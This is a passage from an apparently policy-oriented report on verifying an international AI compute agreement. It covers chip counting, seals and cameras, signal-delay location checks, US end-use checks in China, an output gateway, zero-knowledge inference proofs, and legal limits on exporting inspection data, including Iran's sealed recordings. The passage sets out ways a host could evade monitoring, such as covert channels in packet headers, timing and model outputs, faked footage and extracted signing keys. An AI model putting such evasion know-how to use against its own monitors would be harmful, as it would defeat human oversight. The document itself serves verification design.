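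Sampling the register cannot reveal chips that the host never entered. To find those inside a declared building, inspectors have to pick racks at random, read the serial numbers and ask the host to open the matching entries. This check would still miss chips in an undeclared building. To look for those, the inspecting party could use factory and dealer records to pick the serial number of a chip sold to the host's country, then ask which entry covers it. A host with two declared sites could truck the same chips from one to the other between visits, so inspectors would have to check both sites at once or mark the chips they had counted.

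### Seals and cameras

Tamper-evident seals can show whether someone has opened a rack or server between inspectors' visits. Scher and Thiergart expect them to help detect violators, but not to stop them. Staff at a working data center would constantly have to break seals to make repairs. At the example site, chip failures alone would require opening more than one server a day, and cables, fans and power supplies fail too. Each time, staff would have to record the reason and attach a new numbered seal in front of a camera. Inspectors could then concentrate on the servers opened since their last visit.

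Cameras would also cover the exits and the racks. Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors would probably install their own cameras rather than use the host's, and would point them at the chips to check that nobody removed, added or replaced any. A host might try to fake the footage, which AI-generated video has made easier. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key, each placed in view of at least one other camera. Guards could add laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors already use to detect movement around stored material, so that a forger would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

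With a continuous video feed, the inspecting party could learn the guards' routines, recognize staff and see when technicians rewired a cluster. Avellar and Grunewald would accept this exposure for American export checks. Their proposal has auditors control the video link and upload photographs to a US government database. Under a reciprocal agreement, it would be safer to keep the footage on site during normal operation, on a recorder sealed by both sides. Each day the recorder would give the inspecting party only a hash of that day's video. If a seal was broken without explanation or a count was wrong, inspectors could watch the relevant hours on site and use the hash to check whether the host had edited them. The inspecting party would learn of a theft later than with live video, so this arrangement is less suitable for detecting large thefts. For those, an agreed alarm on the exits could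 report only that something the size of a server had left.

### Locating chips by signal delay

A chip can also help prove where it is. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. It may be much closer, because ordinary network traffic or a deliberate pause could have delayed the answer.

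The two sides can decide how much a location check reveals. If the server reports only whether the chip's answer arrived within 10 milliseconds, the inspecting party learns only that the chip is somewhere inside a very large circle. A shorter limit or several servers would narrow the area. Frequent checks would also show when a chip was switched off, so the agreement should limit how many the inspecting party can request.

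A coarse result is enough for export controls, where the question is usually whether a chip has moved to another country. It is little help in finding the 1,000 chips missing from the example site. Moving them to a building 50 kilometers away would change the round-trip time by about half a millisecond, which normal variation in network traffic could easily hide. Landmark servers therefore cannot replace counting the chips in the racks. The checks also don't work while chips are in a warehouse, in transit, or on an isolated network such as the defense hall might use.

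Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to cheat. A chip's owner could take over a landmark server, or connect the chip through a dedicated fiber that is faster than the ordinary internet. The faster connection would make the chip seem closer than it is if its distance were calculated from normal delays. Calculating from the highest possible speed prevents this, but enlarges the circle in which the chip could be.

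A stolen key would be worse, because someone who extracted it could load it into a cheap computer at the approved location, which would keep answering while the chip was used somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart consider existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states, and the extraction of signing keys from Intel machines in 2025 supports their caution. They discuss adding a separate security processor, enclosed with the AI chip in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the box. Engineers could add such boxes to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install.

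Against ordinary smugglers, a weaker system may be good enough. Developers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

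### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

Chip owners have reason to wonder what else such a feature can do. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. In its notice, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, but gave no technical evidence of a back door.

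Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone reach or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post arguing that chips should not have back doors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. A location check needs neither, since the chip only has to sign a number. But the owner can't easily confirm that the software does nothing more, and in a chip with billions of transistors it is much harder to prove that there is no hidden function than to prove that there is one.

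Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to FDD Action (2026). In March 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The department could choose location checks based on signal delay, audits at the owner's site, or declarations by the companies involved. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, objects that the text calls for audits to be "periodic" rather than random, which would give an owner time to move the evidence.

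The chip industry's trade association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is the only evidence of this, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

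Congressional negotiators have put the act into the annual defense bill, whose text they released on December 8, 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due before a House committee the next day and then needed final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was likely to pass it within days. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that Beijing had already denounced the plan in July.

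If the bill passes, location checks will begin as something one rival imposes on the other, which may make them harder to include in a reciprocal agreement. China would be more likely to accept a separate security processor that its own engineers had examined, with landmark servers run by both sides.

### American end-use checks in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the U.S. Commerce Department that enforces export controls, already inspects exported American technology inside China. It makes site visits, called end-use checks, to see whether a buyer is genuine and uses the goods as promised. These checks are the closest existing practice to a cross-border count of AI chips. Most of the first 100 in China, completed around 2000, were of high-performance computers.

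According to the department, the two governments had taken more than 15 years to agree on those checks. In April 2004 they signed a further agreement on procedures, FreightWaves reported in *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*. China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits, and its officials accompany the Americans. This lets the ministry protect Chinese companies' secrets, but also obstruct checks. A former senior Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2022) said the ministry routinely constrained the visits and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

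China then blocked all end-use checks for more than two years. In October 2022 BIS announced that if it could not complete a check within 60 days, it could move the company to a list of buyers under much stricter export restrictions. Over the following year it completed more than 130 checks in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Worldwide, it completed more than 1,100 checks in over 50 countries in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American goods. An AI agreement would need its own automatic penalty for delay, such as the draft's rule that chips must be switched off if nobody can check them.

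American officers check less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2026). A small sample, such as 300 chips (0.3 percent) at the example site, is persuasive if the host has committed to a complete list and the inspectors choose from it at random. But BIS has no such list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its records show what exporters have shipped over the years, not what a site holds today.

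Even a well-chosen sample fails if the hardware is fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers prepared for an inspection by replacing servers they had already sent to China with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

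Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should verify the identity of everyone who meets them, check stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works. Inspectors could also have each sampled chip sign a random number, which a replica could not do without the original chip's key. At the example site, an engineer could run this test on all 300 chips without showing inspectors the chips' work.

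## Checking workloads so that only the result leaves

A chip's signature on a random number shows inspectors that the chip is genuine, but not what it has been computing. To learn that, they need evidence from the computation itself, which includes the host's code, data and model weights. Under several proposals, a machine would check this evidence and report to the inspecting party only whether the job complied.

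### Lights instead of measurements

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with warheads. The radiation from a warhead can show that it contains weapons-grade plutonium, but a detailed measurement also reveals secrets of its design. In the 1990s, American and Russian specialists worked on information barriers, which are devices that measure something secret and show the inspector only an agreed result. In August 2000, Los Alamos National Laboratory demonstrated one to a Russian delegation, using a plutonium component from an American weapon in a closed container. The device confirmed six properties, including that the plutonium exceeded an agreed mass. It showed the Russians only a red or green light for each property.

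As with a power meter, the inspecting party has to worry that the host has rigged such a device to pass tests and give false results later.

A data center is harder to check than a warhead because it runs thousands of different jobs and soon overwrites most of its intermediate results. An information barrier for AI therefore has to start with a trustworthy record of what the chips did.

### From record to verdict

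The main proposals share five steps:

1. Equipment at the site records the host's jobs, for instance by copying network traffic. The host keeps the records.
2. The equipment sends the inspecting party only a hash of each record.
3. Later, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the host to account for them.
4. The host sends the matching records, with the code and the model, to a verification cluster that both sides accept. The cluster hashes the records to confirm that nobody has changed them, then reruns the jobs to see whether they give the recorded results.
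5. A program that both sides have examined checks the jobs against the agreement and reports pass, fail or inconclusive. The cluster then erases everything else.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a site that answers users' requests. Each packet of data leaving the site contains one token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces in one step, and each hash covers 150 packets. One user's answer has 120 tokens and the next user's has 70, so the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the inspecting party challenges that hash, the host sends both requests and both answers to the verification cluster. If the packets had really contained part of a secretly trained model, the declared model would not produce them from the declared requests.

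As with the chip register, a small random sample is enough even for a large site. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>) of catching at least one. At 150 tokens per record, the cluster would have to regenerate 480,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues assume a speed of 2,000 tokens a second per chip. At that speed, an eight-chip server could do this in about half a minute, plus time to load the models and read the requests.

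Training takes much longer to rerun. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would occupy 64 chips at half speed for three and a half days. A host might also prepare code or data that look harmless in the part of the run that the cluster repeats. Baker and colleagues list developing tests to detect such tricks as an unsolved research problem.

Even if the host is honest, a rerun may not match the record exactly. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together, and a tiny difference occasionally changes a word in the output. The host can log these conditions so that the cluster can reproduce them on the same type of hardware. Cankaya and colleagues report that many inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that gives the same result regardless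 of how many requests are processed together.

### A gateway on the site's outside links

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to do the recording and hashing. They wanted to stop a host from secretly sending out the results of undeclared jobs and to keep the inspecting party from reading the traffic.

The gateway sits on every link between the site's AI chips and the outside world. Customers' requests usually arrive encrypted, and a computer at the edge of the site decrypts them. The gateway comes just after that computer, so it handles both requests and answers in readable form. It hashes the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the inspecting party, over a separate optical fiber. A large site would probably need many gateways working in parallel.

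The design contains no processor that both sides have to trust. The inspecting party relies on the processor that computes the hashes, while the host checks that processor's output through a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fiber between two outputs and has no software to tamper with. One output goes to the inspecting party and the other to the host, which computes the same hashes from its own records and compares them. If the processor added part of a customer's message to its output, the host would see a mismatch. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the host from interfering with the inspecting party's copy.

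Senders can also hide messages in a packet's header, which contains its addressing information. For example, a sender who chooses between port numbers 5000 and 5001 for each connection can transmit one bit each time. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway could overwrite such fields with predictable values, but this would make it easier for hackers to hijack connections. The gateway therefore needs random values, but if either side supplied them alone, that side could hide a message in them.

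The two sides therefore generate the numbers together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, for instance by sending a hash. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. The result is unpredictable as long as one side picked at random, because the other had to commit before seeing that number. The devices prepare large batches in advance, so traffic does not have to wait.

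The gaps between packets could also carry a message. To prevent this, the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. A second retiming device, which the host controls, does the same for the hashes so that the inspecting party's processor cannot send secrets by pausing. The inspecting party uses its own splitter to check that this device has not altered the hashes.

The hash processor handles readable traffic, and the splitters would not reveal a radio or memory chip hidden inside it. The host would have to shield the gateway, pick it at random from several copies (as with the power meters), and keep it on site permanently.

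Nobody has yet tested the gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a site with 100,000 chips might send out 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect commercial equipment to close that gap, and point out that the German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to time-stamp trades. A demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway and one verification server, and they estimate it would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

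### What the host could still hide

The design assumes that the gateway is the only link out of the site. Inspectors would have to look for undeclared cables, radio transmitters, and signals sent through the power lines or by varying the heat the site gives off. This search is difficult in a building that the host controls, and the gateway does not help with it.

The host could also hide data in a model's answers. If the verification cluster tolerates small rounding differences, the host can encode data by choosing among several acceptable answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. If the 60,000 chips that answer customers at the example site each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 12 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about eight days. This is the worst case, with every chip at full capacity and the host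 controlling every answer. Exact reruns would almost eliminate this leak. Faked hardware failures would carry far less, about one kilobit a day even at a site with 200,000 chips.

A gateway makes it hard to remove a trained model from the site, but it cannot stop a forbidden training run inside. A host that used the model on site might need to send out only short conclusions. The 96 percent figure also applies only to records of traffic through the gateway. The 32,000 research chips at the example site send out very little, so a random sample of outgoing packets would hardly ever include their work. To check those chips, inspectors would need taps inside the cluster or a measurement of the site's total computing.

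### How much 3,200 verdicts can carry

The host's main fear is that the inspecting party will use the verification cluster to steal its model. Suppose the inspecting party has secretly rigged the cluster so that each verdict encodes a piece of the model. A verdict with three possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58, bits, so 3,200 verdicts a day carry at most about 5,100 bits. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so stealing it this way would take more than four million years.

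The same 5,100 bits could still leak a short secret, such as about 630 characters of text or 19 encryption keys of 256 bits each. If the inspecting party's hackers had already copied an encrypted file from the host, one key could decrypt it. To reveal less, the cluster could report only how many records passed, failed or were inconclusive, without identifying them. There are about 5.1 million possible sets of totals, so this report would carry only about 22 bits. If any record failed, the inspecting party could ask for details under a separate procedure.

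These limits apply only to the verdicts. The inspecting party also receives a continuous stream of hashes and, as with the chip register, could try to guess the data behind them. A typical language model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so a hash that covered one token would be easy to match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could find any plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing 100 packets together.

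Even if the hashes can't be guessed, their number can reveal how busy the site is. If the gateway produces one hash for every 150 packets, the inspecting party can count them to track traffic each hour. Over several months, it could see customer demand grow and perhaps notice the release of a new model. The gateway could hide this by sending one hash every ten minutes, regardless of traffic. But each hash could then cover ten minutes of work by the 60,000 chips, and rerunning all of it would take a 64-chip cluster more than six days. A Merkle tree like the one for the chip register would avoid this, because the host could open single records. The tree would need dummy entries in its unused places, or its size would reveal the traffic.

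The inspecting party could also learn a secret by asking a series of questions that each seem harmless. If it can ask whether a training run used fewer operations than a threshold it chooses, each answer can halve the range of possible sizes. After ten questions, it would know the size of the run about a thousand times more precisely. Harack and colleagues warn of a similar problem in comparing a host's secret data on its power grid with a rival's estimates, because the rival could design its estimates so that the answers reveal more than the host intended. Negotiators should therefore fix the thresholds in the agreement and limit repeated tests of the same workload. A rival could still compare the answers it does get with satellite images or job advertisements, as Daley describes.

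### Other designs and the trust they require

Several other designs also aim to report only a result. They differ mainly in which equipment and people each side has to trust.

| Design | What the host must trust | What the inspecting party must trust | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway on outside links | The gateway has no hidden radio or memory | No other link leaves the site | Design and software simulation |
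| Verification hardware with a neutral data center | The center's guards and equipment | The same guards, and hardware covering every important link | Proposal; a few years of serious work |
| Taps between chips, with power meters | The devices reveal nothing except to a secured cluster | The host cannot fool the devices or the analysis | Open research problems; meters exist |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Its design, its factory and whoever controls its updates | Its enclosure resists a host that has it permanently | Several years of development |
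| Confidential computing | The chipmaker and whoever guards the machine | The same | On sale, but vulnerable to physical attack |
| Cryptographic proofs | The mathematics and the software that makes the proofs | The mathematics, and that the host really uses the model it proves things about | Working prototypes for answering users, not for training |

Harack and colleagues would install narrow-purpose verification hardware on network links in the host's own data center, where it would produce hashes, and build a second, neutral data center as the verification cluster. Because the hardware does not need the newest chip technology, the two sides could make it together in an older factory that both can inspect. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install it after as little as several months of focused work. If neither side accepts a single device, each could install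 its own, and a third party could add another. A mismatch between the hashes would alert all parties.

The neutral data center would be in a third country or under an international body, and nobody could enter without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to erase or destroy the computers' memory at any time, in case someone attacked the building. A host could misuse that right to erase awkward evidence, but the inspecting party would still have the hashes and could repeat the challenge. Security is a bigger obstacle. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the center would face security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification.

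One proposal would also let the inspecting party hold back a finished model until it passes a check. Hardware at the host's site would encrypt the model with two keys, one from each side, and the inspecting party would supply its key only after the check. This would give the host a strong reason to cooperate, but a rival could delay a commercial release by inventing doubts about the results.

Some questions may require human judgment. Harack and colleagues suggest letting an assessor examine the evidence inside the neutral center and report one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. Because nobody can erase the assessor's memory, they consider having assessors in the most sensitive cases live and work in isolation for years, which they admit would rarely be practical. In a milder precedent, Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source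 code in tightly controlled rooms.

Baker and colleagues would place taps between the chips. These taps could detect an undeclared job even if its results never left the site, but they would have to handle far more data than a gateway. Researchers also still need a reliable way to show that the data come only from the declared job. Harack and colleagues consider recording every exchange between chips impractical and would instead record what enters and leaves groups of dozens or hundreds of chips.

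Power meters are easier to add to an existing site. Baker and colleagues would use them to estimate the total amount of computing, then have a secured cluster check that the declared jobs are genuine and add up to that total. This would cover the research chips that the gateway mostly misses, but it requires predicting each job's power use accurately, which is another unsolved problem. Without accurate predictions, a host could declare its jobs less efficient than they are and hide a forbidden run in the difference. The meters' readings should also go only to the secured cluster, because readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data even from a chip in its protected mode, according to Harack and colleagues.

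A more ambitious design puts a small secure processor beside each AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call such systems FlexHEGs. The processor monitors all data and instructions going to and from the chip, and both sit in a tamper-proof enclosure. Processors on thousands of chips could combine their records into a signed statement that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Trying to open an enclosure would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

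The same processor could enforce rules by blocking forbidden jobs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might stop the chip if the owner missed a required update, perhaps one every three months. After the H20 dispute, China would understandably object to a rival controlling those updates. Petrie and colleagues would allow versions that only verify, and would let several states approve any change to enforced rules. They want a public design, monitored factories, and inspectors who take sample processors apart. They expect sufficiently secure enclosures and sophisticated checks to take several years to develop. In the meantime, a modified network card could do some of the processor's work, while locks, seals and cameras protect the server.

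Confidential computing is the only one of these designs already on sale in leading AI chips. In a verification cluster, it could let the host hide its model and the inspecting party hide its test questions, while both examine the program that compares them. Given the physical attacks of 2025, it cannot replace guards. It is more useful as an additional safeguard in a building where neither side is ever alone with the computers, since Harack and colleagues need it only in the verification cluster and not throughout the host's site.

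### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to take the model to a verification cluster. The host commits to its model's weights. When the model answers a request, the host computes a proof that the committed model produced that answer, and the inspecting party can check the proof without seeing the weights. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged zero-knowledge proofs potentially ideal but impractical at scale.

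They have since become much more practical. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026), published on November 2, introduced a system called FlashProve and mentioned checking compliance with AI pacing requirements as one possible use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented another system the same month and compared the two. In the next table, the overhead for FlashProve comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the other figures come from *Sable*.

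| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | Qwen models with about 32 billion parameters |
| Proof size | About 18.8 megabytes per request | About 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Speed on one processor | About 111 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Time compared with ordinary use | 70 to 95 times as long | 41 to 50 times as long |
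| What it checks | By default, one token after up to 1,024 others | The whole answer |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Which system a host could use for a secret model depends on the last row. Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs like Sable's would leak a closed model's weights. A host that answered 3,200 challenges every quarter would reach that number in the seventh quarter. Sable is therefore suited to models whose weights are already public.

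With FlashProve, one H100 could process 3,200 passages of 1,024 tokens in a little over eight hours. The proofs would total about 60 gigabytes, compared with the 5,100 bits that leave a verification cluster. The host would rely on the mathematics to ensure that the proofs reveal nothing about the weights. A computer-checked proof in the language Lean covers FlashProve's protocol, but the developers have only tested the programs that implement it, so a programming error could still leak information.

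Proving every answer would take far too many chips. At 70 times the normal computing time, the example site would need another 4.2 million chips to keep up with the 60,000 that serve customers. The host would instead have to commit to all its answers and prove only those the inspecting party picked.

Both systems also prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that varies between runs. Sable's version of one Qwen model picked the same most likely next token as the original 86 percent of the time. For FlashProve, the figure was between 91 and 93 percent on two sets of text. A host would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the proofs would not cover the model they use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) removes this requirement by proving answers from ordinary, unmodified serving software.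 Its system checks that each operation's rounding stays within set limits. In tests on five models, it wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations.

These proofs are best suited to rules about which model a host uses. If an agreement requires developers to test a model before release, a proof can show that customers are getting the tested model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about AI verification, describes proving which version of a model is running as commercially useful and technically feasible with current methods. None of the three systems proves how a model was trained, and a host can offer no proof for a forbidden run, so inspectors would still need chip counts, power readings or taps to enforce a training limit.

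The defense hall at the example site would be the hardest place to use any of these methods. A defense ministry is unlikely to send classified records to a neutral country. It might accept a verification cluster inside the hall that inspectors had examined and sealed before any secrets went in. The cluster could then show its result with a colored light, like the device at Los Alamos. But the inspectors would have to leave it in a building they could not enter, and would need good evidence that nobody had replaced it. Until engineers have built such a cluster and both sides have tried to cheat it, the ministry would have to offer something simpler, such as slow links, fewer chips or a visit.

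## Legal limits on taking inspection data out of the country

A cluster sealed inside the defense hall would keep the host's records on site, but the inspecting party will still want to take some evidence home, because a government that has only its inspectors' word for a violation will struggle to convince its allies. The agreement therefore needs a clause on what may leave the host's country. A gateway can limit the data sent over a cable, but the clause also has to cover notebooks, photographs and drives. It has to fit national laws that already restrict many of the same transfers.

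### What the AI proposals leave open

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors from taking away the training data they review before approving a run. Inspectors on a challenge inspection may report only what is pertinent to the agreement. But the draft sets no general limit on which records may cross a border, and it requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives. Another article denies governments access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft does not settle whether that article or the sharing requirement prevails if the technical body holds a copy of such a model. The Director-General may also release detailed information to governments or the public if that may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

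Other proposals mostly treat the export of inspection data as an engineering question. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier, a program that one country writes and the other must run on the inputs and outputs of its own models. The classifier sends back only a short verdict, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", and a multinational committee could examine rejected items on computers with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart would hide the verdicts from the host so that it can't learn how to evade the classifier. The host could then limit how much data leaves the country but could not read that data.

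The design by Cankaya and colleagues sends the inspecting party only hashes, but it does not cover the verification cluster. The cluster's location matters for export law because, if it is in another country, every challenge sends readable records abroad.

Baker and colleagues come closest to a legal rule with their option of storing sensitive records in the data owner's jurisdiction. They also propose that inspectors read measuring devices' logs on site, under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does.

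### Five possible clauses

The next table compares five clauses that negotiators could write. It draws on these proposals and on practice in other fields. Nobody has tried any of the clauses at an AI data center, so the entries on abuse are inferences.

| Clause | Gain in secrecy | Loss in assurance | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaves except the inspectors' conclusion | Highest, apart from what inspectors remember | Nobody at home can check the conclusion | The host disputes the finding, then destroys the records |
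| Only hashes and verdicts leave | Readable records stay in the country | The inspecting party depends on the cluster and on the host keeping its records | The host "loses" the records behind an awkward hash |
| Records leave after the host has reviewed them, within a deadline | The host can remove unrelated secrets | The host may remove evidence too | The host deletes too much, or the inspecting party asks for too much |
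| Records go to a neutral site | The rival government does not hold them | Small, if the site is secure and the records are complete | Either side hacks the site or puts pressure on its staff |
| A sealed copy stays with the host | Nobody abroad sees the records until both sides open the seal | Evidence may arrive late or never | The host withholds access to win concessions on something else |

The first clause suits a simple count of chips, where two governments may accept a signed number, but it works poorly for a suspected violation because the inspectors would have no evidence to present.

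Hashes are more useful, but a customs officer could not tell them from stolen data, since both look like random characters. If the 60,000 chips that serve customers at the example site ran at full capacity, a gateway that produced one hash for every 150 packets would also send out about 15 terabytes of hashes a week. The clause therefore has to give the host the right to recompute every hash from its own records, which the optical splitters in the gateway design make possible. Negotiators could set a maximum size for verdicts. Baker and colleagues propose that a compliance test normally reveal only yes or no, and reveal more if the result is ambiguous and the host cooperates. They warn that even a few kilobytes could contain an algorithm or some training data.

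Rivals have sometimes agreed to export much more data. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other recordings of almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play them, according to Scher and colleagues. But each recording covered a single missile flight, while a data center's records cover the work of thousands of unrelated customers.

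A neutral site, such as the data center that Harack and colleagues propose, would still legally be in a foreign country, even though it seems like a natural compromise. The host country's courts might order the site to hand over records, and the host could not undo a leak. The treaty would need to give the site immunity similar to an embassy's.

### The American rule on chemical samples

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to send samples to approved laboratories in other countries if they cannot finish the analysis on site. But the U.S. law that implements the convention, in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, prohibits sending samples collected in the country for analysis to "any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". The plant's owner also decides who takes the sample.

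American samples can still leave the plant for OPCW-approved laboratories in the United States. These include Lawrence Livermore and the Army's chemical center at Edgewood, both of which work for the US government. Testing there may reassure other countries when the suspect is a private company, but much less when it is the Army. Any state with something to hide could also adopt the same rule and cite the American example. No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, so the rule had not yet been tested in the hardest case.

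An AI agreement could adapt the rule by requiring the host's records to go to a verification cluster inside the host's territory. A foreign government could keep a hash of each file and use it to confirm from a distance that the cluster examined the right one. This is an advantage over physical samples, since a government cannot confirm from a distance that a laboratory tested the right flask. The foreign government would still need to trust the cluster, so inspectors from both sides would have to guard it. A ban on removing digital evidence must also cover copies, screenshots and handwritten notes, because these can carry a file's contents out of the country while the original stays in place.

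Other parts of the American law would work poorly for AI inspections. The law bars inspections from extending to research, personnel, sales, or pricing data unless the convention requires it. Chemical inspectors can usually do without a plant's research files, but AI inspectors may need a site's research files as evidence, since a forbidden training run would probably look like any other experiment. An AI law that copied these exclusions would need to specify which research records inspectors may see.

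### Iran's sealed recordings

In February 2021 Iran adopted the last of the five clauses. It had agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear program and accept extra monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran's parliament responded with a law that ended the extra monitoring on February 23, 2021. Two days before that deadline, the head of the IAEA reached a temporary understanding in Tehran that allowed necessary monitoring to continue for up to three months, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The Arms Control Association reported that the details were in an unpublished technical annex.

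The cameras kept recording, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The two sides extended the arrangement beyond the first three months, and the equipment was serviced every three months. Under a joint statement of September 2021, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Iran agrees to continued surveillance of nuclear sites*, agency staff could service the equipment and replace the storage media, which then stayed there under both sides' seals. The agency hoped to watch the recordings once Iran returned to the 2015 deal and reconstruct what had happened in the meantime, which inspectors call recovering continuity of knowledge.

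Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, said in December 2021 that the UN nuclear agency would not see the recordings until the sanctions ended, according to The News International's *Iran says UN can’t see nuclear images until sanctions end*. Iran thus made access depend on a condition the UN agency did not control.

Some of the evidence had already disappeared. In June 2021, an incident that Iran called an Israeli attack damaged cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Inspectors saw the four cameras in September and found one destroyed and another severely damaged. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Iran did not let the agency install replacements until December, and the agency could not rule out that the workshop had produced parts in the meantime.

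On June 8, 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove its monitoring equipment. Over the next three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems and left them under seal at the sites. The agency's director general wrote that the existing recordings might still be useful if the equipment was put back within three to four weeks, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). The equipment was not put back in time. The Financial Tribune quoted Kamalvandi as saying of the recordings, "We did not give them the data."

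By September the IAEA warned that it would face considerable challenges even if Iran handed over everything, because it had not seen the recordings and would first have to check that they were complete and accurate. Three years later the agency no longer expected to restore its knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and heavy water (IAEA, 2025). A later inspection agreement, reached in Cairo, ended in November 2025 (IAEA, 2026). A year after that, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

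The arrangement was still better than switching the cameras off in February 2021 would have been. It kept most of them running for more than 15 months while diplomats tried to revive the deal, and the recordings would have been valuable if the talks had succeeded. Its weakness was that the agency had no second copy of the recordings and no fixed date on which it could open the seals.

An AI agreement would have much less time to recover from an interruption. The IAEA thought it might recover from a gap of three or four weeks, but the example site could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than six hours. A sealed log would therefore need a hash held abroad, a second encrypted copy in another building, and an opening date that does not depend on sanctions or any other dispute. If the host refused to open the log on that date, the chips would have to stop running.

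### Chinese audit papers in Hong Kong

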